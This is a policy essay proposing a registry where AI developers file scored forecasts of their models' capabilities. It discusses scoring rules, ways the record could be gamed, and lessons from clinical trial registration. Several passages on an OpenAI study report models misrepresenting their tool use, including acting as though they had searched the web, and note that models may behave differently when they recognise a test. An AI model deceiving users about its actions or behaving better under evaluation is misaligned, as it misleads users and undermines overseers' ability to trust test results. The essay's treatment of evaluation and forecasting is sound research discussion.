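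METR doesn't test every model. Its public page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measured horizon. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. A registry that relied on METR would need to pay for the extra work or name a second tester.

### How earlier extrapolations fared

Horizons have grown faster than the original trend implied. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Doubling every 207 days from there gives about 13 hours by November 20, 2026, and even the fastest rate in the confidence interval gives only 21 hours. METR's figure on that date was up to 27 hours, though on a different set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues had noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024, but their main forecast used the longer history. They expected horizons to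 pass 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current rate, public models would get there around September 2027.

Other forecasters overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking in early 2025 that there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant 8-hour horizons by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached only about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, down from 185 days the previous year, but this was still too slow to reach 8 hours by August.

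The best-documented forecast comes from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. After METR published its result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

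Cotra's original forecast was very good by METR's November figure, and her revision was about four times too high. But the revision was about the true ability of the best agents on software tasks like those in METR's set, while the November figure covers public models on new tasks. She may therefore have been right about what she meant to predict. A registry would keep both forecasts, each tied to a stated measurement, so that nobody could later replace the first with the second or choose between them.

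*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by Ramez Naam, objects more broadly that such forecasts describe tidy test tasks and not the work people want done. Naam compared them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs inside the companies. One extrapolation, which converts a general benchmark index into METR-style horizons, had the best models completing 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time in September 2026. This was 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data, which works out at about 12 minutes.

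Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's figure of 27 hours is for tasks that models complete half the time, and its horizons for 80% success have been at least four times shorter, but a large gap would remain even after allowing for this. OpenAI's figure is closer to what matters for automating research, but outsiders can't reproduce it, and it will change as employees give their agents different work. A company could register forecasts of both. If the METR horizon rose as expected and the internal one did not, readers would learn that the model had improved more on tests than on the company's work.

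### How well outsiders predict AI progress

Outsiders' forecasts are a natural comparison for a developer's own. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to answer forecasting questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been settled, and the Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

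Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each had assigned to what happened on four AI questions.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

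The averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Knowledge of the field evidently helped, and a developer that also knows its own plans might do better still. But the four failures were closely related, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress was likely to miss on all of them. If a developer registered twenty forecasts about one model, a single mistaken assumption could likewise make many of them wrong.

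An earlier contest had a similar result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score was about 50%. Developers' forecasts would not have to be very accurate to beat those outsiders made in these contests, at least on benchmarks.

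The Institute has since started a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In early results, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how soon they would come. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a round of questions about AI's effect on AI research. In a later round, published in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists forecast METR's time horizon. If developers answered the same questions on the same dates, readers could compare their answers with the panel's and see how much inside knowledge improved the forecasts.

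### Whether publishing a forecast could itself be dangerous

A developer that expects its next model to reach a dangerous level may have good reasons not to announce it. Criminals would learn which model to wait for, and a hostile government would learn which company to steal from and roughly when. Rivals might hurry their own training or spend less time on safety. Some developers could welcome the attention, however, because investors would learn from the same warning that the model will be powerful.

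However, much of this information is already available, because companies publish definitions of their danger levels and criminals can try each new model when it comes out. Nobody can learn how to carry out an attack from a probability and a date. The forecasts would be more useful to people who need time to prepare, such as hospital administrators replacing old software or officials deciding whether to tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

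The risk depends largely on how much else the developer discloses. A forecast such as "a 30% chance of reaching our cyberattack level by June" gives defenders useful notice. If the developer also named the software it expected the model to break into, or explained the training method behind its confidence, it would help attackers and rivals much more. Anthropic made a similar distinction in METR's assessment, allowing the broad conclusions to appear but withholding much of the evidence.

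A few months' public notice would help defenders less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, while new vaccines and treatments take much longer. A developer could give a biological forecast to a government body first and publish it once the stronger safeguards were in place. The forecast would still need a verifiable date, or the developer could use the delay to change its prediction after seeing the results.

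## How to write and score a registry entry

A forecast can be scored only if the developer has specified its date, which model it covers, how testers will measure the result and what happens if plans change. For example, an invented company, Larch, will start training a large model on March 1, 2027. A month earlier, it registers two forecasts: a range for the model's score on a programming benchmark, and the probability that the model will reach a dangerous-capability level for cyberattacks. Larch defines this level by a fixed set of hacking challenges, so that its own decision about safeguards can't affect the score.

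### What the entry contains

| Field | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | The first model that Larch trains with more than 10^26 operations after February 1, 2027 |
| Planned computing power | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| Benchmark | CodeFix (invented), version 2.1, all 500 problems |
| Danger level | The model solves at least 30 of 60 listed hacking challenges, each of which takes an expert about eight hours |
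| Tools and elicitation | Command line, no internet access; one attempt per programming problem and five per hacking challenge; at least 400 hours of staff time spent drawing out the model's ability |
| Probabilities | 80% that the benchmark score will be between 50% and 70%, with 10% on either side; 10% that the model will reach the danger level |
| Judge and scoring date | A named outside laboratory, 60 days after training ends and no later than December 31, 2027 |
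| If the run changes | Above 4 × 10^26 operations, other forecasts apply: a score between 55% and 75%, and a 15% chance of reaching the danger level |
| If Larch cancels the run | Larch gives its reason, the judge tests the latest saved version, and the forecasts stay on Larch's record as unresolved |

Larch identifies its model by a rule because a company can train several models and decide later which of them a forecast was about. Similarly, researchers who use language models in their studies can try several and report the one that gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests a way to prevent this. In March 2026 the researchers registered an analysis and committed to running it on mid-tier conversational models that four named companies would release after the registration date, excluding "mini" and "lite" versions. Six models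 qualified. The main test used xAI's Grok 4.20, and the follow-up tests used the other five.

The version number keeps changes to the benchmark from affecting how the entry is scored. Without a final scoring date, Larch could put off a bad result by extending the training.

OpenAI has registered one set of forecasts with most of these parts, though they concerned misbehaviour rather than capability and OpenAI filed them after training the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave once people were using it. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, had GPT-5.4 write a new one and counted the bad replies. On March 6, 2026, before the release, they filed a predicted rate for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about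 the tools the model had used. They also fixed the scoring formula, the statistical test, the simpler forecasts they hoped to beat and the two weeks in which they would measure the real rates.

After the release, the team made its simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on April 20. It says nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. It then found two mistakes in the figures behind the simpler forecasts, and correcting them made those forecasts more accurate. These changes affected whether OpenAI's method passed the usual 5% standard when compared with forecasts based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The probability of seeing such a large advantage by luck was 13% with the original predictions, 0.6% with the new ones and 4.7% after the corrections. OpenAI published all three results and warned readers not to treat the last one as a confirmation.

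A registry can avoid this uncertainty by always treating the original entry as the official one. Larch could still file updates, which the judge would score separately so that readers could see whether the updates improved the forecast. Someone other than Larch should make any corrections after the results are in, because Larch would have more reason to look for mistakes that hurt its score than for ones that helped it.

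### Scoring a probability

The usual penalty for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − x)^2

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Larch's model solves 33 of the 60 hacking challenges and so reaches the danger level. Larch had said 10%, so its score is (0.10 − 1)^2, or 0.81. A panel of outside forecasters had said 25%, so its score is 0.5625. If the model had fallen short, Larch would have scored 0.01 and the panel 0.0625.

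Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. Suppose Larch privately believed that the chance was 25%. It would expect an average score of 0.1875 if it reported 25%, 0.21 if it reported 10% and 0.25 if it reported 0%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof that this holds for any belief. If q is the probability that the forecaster believes, the expected score is:

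(p − q)^2 + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)^2 is zero only when p equals q, so the expected penalty is lowest when p equals q. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and x, without the square, Larch would expect a penalty of 0.375 for reporting its true belief of 25% and only 0.25 for reporting 0%, so it would do better to lie.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows how badly an improper rule can mislead. It examines about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, which were overconfident because the five computer simulations behind each forecast disagreed too little. Under four proper rules, the forecasts scored best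 when the researchers made the spread between 1.6 and 2.4 times as wide. Under an improper rule that gives credit in direct proportion to the probability density at the value that occurred, the forecasts scored best when the researchers shrank the spread to a twentieth of its original width, which made the overconfidence far worse.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −ln p, where p is now the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Larch scores 2.30 and the panel 1.39. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when something happens that the forecaster considered nearly impossible. A developer that had given such an event a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98 and one that had given it 0.1% gets 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. This makes the logarithmic score useful for rare dangers, where a chance of 1 in 100 may call for different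 precautions than a chance of 1 in 1,000.

Under the logarithmic score, a developer that gave a 0% probability to something that then happened would receive an infinite penalty, which would outweigh everything else on its record. To prevent this, the registry could accept only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. It could also publish both scores, provided it announced beforehand which was the main one.

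### Comparing the score with a baseline

A Brier score depends on how hard the question was as well as on the forecaster's ability. Weather forecasters therefore often compare a score with that of a baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0. Against the outside panel, Larch's skill is 1 − 0.81/0.5625, or −0.44.

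Gneiting and Raftery warn that this ratio is generally improper, even when both scores in it come from a proper rule. For example, the registry would divide Larch's score by 0.5625 if the model reached the danger level but by only 0.0625 if it didn't, so an error would count much more if the model fell short. A developer that believed the probability was 10% would get the best expected skill by reporting about 1%. The advantage of misreporting becomes negligible when the ratio uses averages over many independent forecasts, but developers' records will be short for years.

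Subtracting Larch's score from the panel's solves the problem. The difference is −0.2475, and it would have been +0.0525 if the model had fallen short. Larch's report can't change the panel's score, so Larch still does best by being honest. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this difference in a public contest for AI systems that forecast world events, with prices on a betting market as the baseline.

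### Scoring a range

For the benchmark forecast, the registry could use the interval score that Gneiting and Raftery recommend:

interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance of the result outside the range

A lower score is again better. The letter α stands for the probability that the forecaster assigned to results outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point by which the result misses the range adds 10 to the score. The table compares Larch's range with a wider one.

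| Result | Score for 50 to 70 | Score for 40 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 20 | 40 |
| 71 | 30 | 40 |
| 74 | 60 | 40 |

If the model scores 71, Larch's narrower range gets the better forecast score, even though 71 is outside it, because the miss is small. At 74, the wider range does better.

This score also rewards honesty. If Larch raises the top of its range by one point, that always adds 1 to its score, but it also subtracts 10 if the result is above the range. The change lowers Larch's expected score as long as Larch sees more than a 10% chance of a result above the range, so it does best to put the top exactly where that chance is 10%. The same reasoning applies to the bottom. If the registry only checked whether the result fell inside the range, Larch could forecast 0 to 100 and never be wrong.

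### Building a track record

A developer's record should start with its average difference from a common baseline, though how good the record looks can depend on which baseline is chosen. Williams and colleagues also compared their predictions for GPT-5.4 with the simple prediction that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. On average, OpenAI's method did no better than this. It was useful mainly where behaviour changed, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. A registry should therefore include a simple baseline, such as the continuation of a published trend, as well as a panel.

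Convening a panel of experts for every new model is expensive. A language model could supply forecasts cheaply, and the registry could put the same questions to the same language model for every company. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests language models on a related task, forecasting the results of training runs. It uses 150 runs from each of three stages of training. Before testing any forecaster, the researchers computed a code from the data that would reveal any later change to the data. A registry would need similar precautions, because a language model that had already read about a result would not be forecasting it.

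The next thing to check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked the calibration of 169,163 American rain forecasts. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. By their formula, if these forecasts had been well calibrated, the figure would almost always have fallen between 18.5% and 21.5%. The cause may have been the forecasters' tools rather than their judgement, because they edited a verbal description of the weather and software turned it into a probability. A calibration check can therefore reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

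The registry should also publish whether a developer's misses fell above or below its forecast ranges. If Larch's 80% ranges are well calibrated, about one result in ten should land above the range and one in ten below. A developer whose results keep landing above its ranges is underestimating its models, which is the more dangerous mistake. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4 were also more often too low than too high. The published figures cover nine kinds of forbidden content, and the prediction was too low for six, too high for two and right to the nearest decimal for one. But if the nine were independent and errors in both directions equally likely, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to two about 29% of the time.

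Small numbers will be a problem for every developer's record. Suppose a company gives a 10% chance to each of eight dangerous events, and the true chance is 30% each time. The probability that at most one of them happens is:

0.7^8 + 8 × 0.3 × 0.7^7 = 0.26

If a company gives each of these events a 10% chance when the true chance is 30%, at most one will happen about a quarter of the time, and the company's record will look fine. If 10% had been correct, at most one would happen 81% of the time. A clean record of this length is therefore only about three times as likely from an accurate company as from one that understates the risks threefold.

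It takes even longer to establish that a developer forecasts better than outsiders. Suppose Larch always said 10%, the panel always said 25%, and the true probability was always 10%. Larch's average advantage in Brier score would be only 0.0225. A registry would need about 100 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage, by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula. In their example, where the events are close to even odds, detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts. A company that trained two large models a year and registered ten forecasts for each would take five years to reach 100. In practice it would take longer, because forecasts about the same model tend to succeed or fail together.

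A short record can still expose a gross error. If Larch gave a 1% chance to each of three unrelated events and all three happened, either its forecasts were wrong or a one-in-a-million coincidence had occurred. For the first few years, a registry could identify badly overconfident developers but could not show which of the careful ones was best.

The other reason not to publish a league table is that ranking forecasters can remove the incentive to be honest that a proper score gives them. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both are honest, the forecaster who believes 80% gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she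 thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* finds that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate, even if they also care about their score.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a single winner always makes honesty the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which forecasters with better scores have better odds. A lottery might suit a contest with a cash prize, but it would be an odd way to decide which developer gets a reputation for good forecasting. A registry would do better to publish each developer's difference from the baseline, with its margin of error and without ranks, though journalists could still compile their own ranking.

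### Ways to game the record

A developer could improve its average score by adding forecasts that are almost certain to come true. Suppose Larch registers ten more forecasts, each giving a 99% chance that its model will pass some easy test. If all ten come true, its average Brier score falls from 0.81 to about 0.07. But the panel would also have said 99%, so Larch's total deficit against the panel would still be 0.2475. The average deficit would shrink, because the registry would divide the total by eleven instead of one. To prevent that too, the registry could set core questions that every developer must answer and report those results separately. Gneiting and Raftery make the related point that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have faced the same situations.

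Vague wording lets a developer argue afterwards that it was right, but wording that seems exact can also fail. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* at first counted an ability as present once a model reached half of the highest score in its training run. In one set of published models, a single outlier late in training distorted that maximum, so the paper switched to fixed thresholds throughout. Larch's "30 of 60 challenges" is a fixed threshold, while "twice as good as our last model" would depend on another measurement. Before accepting an entry, the judge could also have two people apply its wording to an existing model. If they disagreed about the outcome, Larch would have to rewrite the entry.

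Larch could also adjust the model to fit the forecast by training it on problems like those in CodeFix and stopping once its score entered the predicted range. The forecast would come true, but people would learn little from it about the model's general ability. To prevent this, the judge could write new problems of the same kind, keep them secret until training ended and use them for the official score. Testing an older model on both sets would show whether the new problems were equally hard. Chan also suggests varying the available tools and even the tasks, for instance by asking about different chemical weapons from those in the developer's own tests. He adds that the restrictions should not be so tight that nobody could predict the results of even a well-understood model.

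In its other forecast, Larch gave the model only a 10% chance of reaching the danger level, so Larch would benefit if testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The entry therefore sets a minimum testing effort and assigns the official test to an outside laboratory. For extra protection, other qualified testers could have three months to try the same challenges with the same tools and number of attempts, and the highest valid result would count.

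OpenAI's largest error shows how much a test's set-up can matter. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as though it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Without them, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, not 21. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and tests are often easy to recognise. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, but did the same for only about 5% of real conversations.

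Larch could also try to avoid a bad score by keeping the model private or cancelling the run. Keeping the model private doesn't help on its own, because the entry comes due whether or not Larch releases it. Cancellation is harder to deal with. If the registry ignored cancelled runs, Larch could escape any forecast that was about to fail by cancelling the run. If the registry gave cancelled runs the worst possible score, it would punish companies for stopping a run that looked dangerous. Scoring the unfinished model would also be unfair, since it might fall short of a level the finished model would have reached.

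The least bad choice is to leave cancelled forecasts out of the average but display them prominently, with the reason for the cancellation and the results of tests on the latest saved version. Readers could then calculate the average twice, first assuming that all the cancelled forecasts had succeeded and then that they had all failed. If the developer's record looked good only on the first assumption, readers would know not to rely on it.

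Finally, a company could file forty forecasts and advertise only the five best. The registry can prevent this by publishing all of a company's forecasts on one page, with the overall result. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's contest stores all forecasts on a public blockchain for the same purpose. But anyone can join the contest with a new account, so one forecaster could open several and advertise only the most successful. A registry for developers should tie entries to the parent company and accept one forecast per question, so that one subsidiary can't forecast 10% while another forecasts 90%.

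### Marking understatement more heavily

A simple example confirms Chan's warning that heavier penalties for underestimates would lead developers to exaggerate. Suppose the registry triples the Brier score whenever the event happens. A developer that believes the chance is 10% then gets its best expected score by reporting 25%, and one that believes 25% does best by reporting 50%. Readers couldn't convert the figures back or tell an honest 25% from an inflated 10%, because they wouldn't know which developers had inflated their forecasts or by how much.

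Public attention can have the same effect even if the official score is symmetric. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that people tend to judge forecasts only after a disaster, which rewards forecasters for predicting disaster every time. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The country's supreme court acquitted them in 2015. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 cases, a forecaster who always guessed much too high had an average error of 2.51, against 0.64 for the best possible forecaster. But among the highest 5% or so of outcomes, the one who guessed too high did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

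Evaluators can avoid this by scoring every entry, including the many in which nothing dramatic happens, and grouping entries by what the developer forecast rather than by what occurred. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends telling forecasters about the evaluation procedure beforehand, so that they know exaggerating won't improve their scores.

A registry can penalise understatement more heavily than overstatement without encouraging exaggeration, provided the penalties match the threshold for action. Suppose a government wants to prepare its defences whenever the chance of a new cyberattack capability is above 20%. The registry could give a developer a penalty of 0.80 if it forecast less than 20% and the event happened, and 0.20 if it forecast more than 20% and the event didn't happen. The penalty for understatement would then be four times as large. Even so,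 a developer that believed the chance was 10% would have an expected penalty of 0.08 if it honestly forecast less than 20%, and 0.18 if it exaggerated. Forecasting more than 20% lowers the expected penalty only when the developer believes the chance is above 20%, in which case the forecast is honest.

This penalty shows only whether a developer believes the probability is above or below 20%, so the registry would add it to the Brier score. The total is still strictly proper. Larch, which said 10%, would score 0.81 + 0.80, or 1.61, while the panel's score would remain 0.5625. More elaborate rules combine penalties at many thresholds and give extra weight to the probabilities that matter most for decisions. *Evaluating Probabilities* develops a family of asymmetric rules and applies one to a large set of rain forecasts.

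The registry could ask for a more cautious upper limit on a range instead of increasing the penalty for results above it. If the penalty rose from 10 to 30 for each point by which the result exceeded the range, an honest developer would raise its upper limit until it saw only a 1-in-30 chance of a higher result. Asking for that limit directly would produce the same number, and readers would know what it meant.

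The threshold penalty is harder to explain than the Brier score, and someone would have to choose the threshold. A new registry would probably do better to use the Brier score alone and publish the direction of each developer's misses beside it. Readers could then spot developers that repeatedly understated or exaggerated what their models could do.

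## What clinical trial registration achieved

Any forecast registry would have to get people to file honest entries and then report what happened, and medicine has a quarter of a century of experience with this problem. Investigators now register almost all the trials that appear in medical journals. But in roughly a quarter to a third of properly registered trials, the published main outcome differs from the registered one. Nearly 30% of the trials required to post results under US law have posted none, and the US regulator does not appear to have fined anyone for this.

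### How registration became normal

Congress called for a public registry of trials in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Many trials were later registered because medical journals required it. From July 2005, journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a new trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. Trials already under way had until September to register. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted 13,153 entries in May and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73% in under five months.

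The journals' threat worked because registering a trial takes little effort and being unable to publish it is a serious setback. Academic investigators need articles for their careers, and drug companies need them to persuade doctors.

A 2007 US law also required trial sponsors (the companies, universities and other bodies responsible for trials) to post results, generally within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. For a decade people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled this, and the first results under it came due in January 2018 (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*).

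### Fewer positive results in heart trials

The most striking change that coincided with registration was a drop in the share of large cardiovascular trials that found a benefit. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Each tested a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

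Registration could cause such a drop by stopping investigators from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a drug has no effect and its investigators measure twelve unrelated outcomes. Under the usual 5% standard, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.975^12 = 0.26

Real outcomes are often related, which lowers the figure. But 12 of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If their investigators had been free to present that outcome as the main one, between 12 and 14 of the 25 would have looked positive, which is about half and close to the 57% before 2000. This shows how much outcome switching registration could have prevented, but not that earlier investigators actually switched outcomes.

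Anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop, because registration and publication date coincide exactly in this sample. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against some rival explanations. For instance, the later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them compared the treatment with a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less room to help, and the Institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change.

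Their list of trials suggests that a change in what was measured explains part of the drop. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can often change without preventing any deaths, compared with only 4 of the 25 later trials. But even among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their investigators must have registered them partway through. Registration might have stopped the investigators from changing the main outcome at the end, but it can't have influenced the original design.

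Null results can also become more common without any new registration rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) reports that the share of fertility trials without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, long after leading journals had begun to require registration. Over the same years, the share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The first period contains only five trials, so the trend could easily be chance.

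Comparing trials from the same period is more informative than comparing trials from before and after a rule. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* compares 38 articles in journals that required registration with 33 in journals that didn't. The published main outcome differed from the registered one in 34% of the articles in journals that required registration and 58% of the others. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because journals that require registration may attract more careful investigators.

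It would be at least as hard to tell whether an AI registry was working. If developers' forecasts improved after it opened, better scaling laws might be the reason. The organisers could learn more by requiring forecasts for some benchmarks a year before requiring them for others, then comparing the two groups.

### Investigators still switch outcomes

Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, looked for the registry entries of 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. They found no entry for 28%. Only 147 trials (46%) had an entry that was made before the trial ended and gave a clear main outcome. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the published main outcome differed from the registered one. The team could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically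 significant result.

*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (2019) describes a similar check of 559 trials ten years later. Only 4 trials (0.7%) had no registry entry. Investigators had properly registered 70% of the trials but still changed a main outcome in 33% of those. The two samples come from different fields and journals, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that registration had become nearly universal while switching outcomes remained about as common as before.

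Other counts are similar. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 studies, and in the median study 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found such discrepancies in 27% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease. Some of these changes may be innocent. The most common one in the 2024 sample was to when the outcome was measured, and investigators can have good reasons to change a plan, though they should tell readers.

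*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct the record when someone pointed out a switched outcome. The team took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each article with the plan made before the trial. They accepted any change that the article declared, but 58 trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies.

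That figure is much higher than the others because it includes secondary outcomes. The articles reported only 55% of these correctly, compared with 76% of main outcomes. On average, each article also added about five outcomes without identifying them as new.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published 16 of its 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters sent to them. The *New England Journal* had the best record of the five journals, with 96% of main outcomes reported correctly. Its editors replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. But all five journals were listed as endorsing a reporting standard that requires authors to declare changes to a trial's outcomes.

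Journals had enforced the part of registration that was easy to check. An editor can ask for a registration number in seconds, while Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours to compare each article with its plan. An AI registry could make this comparison much quicker by using fixed fields like those in Larch's entry. If the forecast and the result are both scores on version 2.1 of the same benchmark, anyone can compare them in minutes.

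### Late and missing results

After the 2017 rule made clear which trials the law covered, DeVito and colleagues could measure how many sponsors obeyed it. They excluded 666 trials whose sponsors had permission to delay reporting, which is mainly available for products not yet on the market. The remaining 4,209 trials were due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and at all for 64%, leaving 1,523 trials with no results. The median time to reporting was 424 days, 59 more than the law allowed.

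The most experienced sponsors, those with the most registered trials, had about twelve times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time, after adjustment for other differences. Companies' odds were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. US government bodies had the worst record, reporting only 31% of their trials on time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day that trial results are late. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine. In 2018 an FDA analyst told them that the agency's goal was voluntary compliance.

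Reporting may have improved a little since then. In April, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. DeVito and colleagues had found 36%, though the two analyses may not have covered the same kinds of trial. On March 30, the FDA had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

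The FDA uses its formal powers much more rarely. It first sends a warning letter called a pre-notice and gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If it then decides the sponsor has broken the law, it can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, and daily fines become possible after another 30 days. By mid-2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties listed no fines and eight notices, the earliest from April 2021.

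The FDA sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). It had sent Duchesnay a pre-notice in March about a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents. The company had entered results into the system in June 2022 but never completed the submission. If someone had been checking, a reminder might have solved this years earlier.

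### Whether naming sponsors was enough

Researchers at Oxford did much of the checking that the FDA did not do in public. The Bennett Institute's website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue trials, names and ranks their sponsors, and estimates the fines the US government could have imposed. The institute was still updating it in November 2026.

Naming sponsors does not seem to have been enough to change their behaviour. The Oxford team published its method in February 2018, but DeVito and colleagues found that the share of trials reported on time levelled off that July and had not risen by September 2019. This before-and-after comparison, like the earlier one, can't rule out an effect, because reporting might have worsened without the tracker, and fourteen months is a short time for a university to reorganise how it handles trials.

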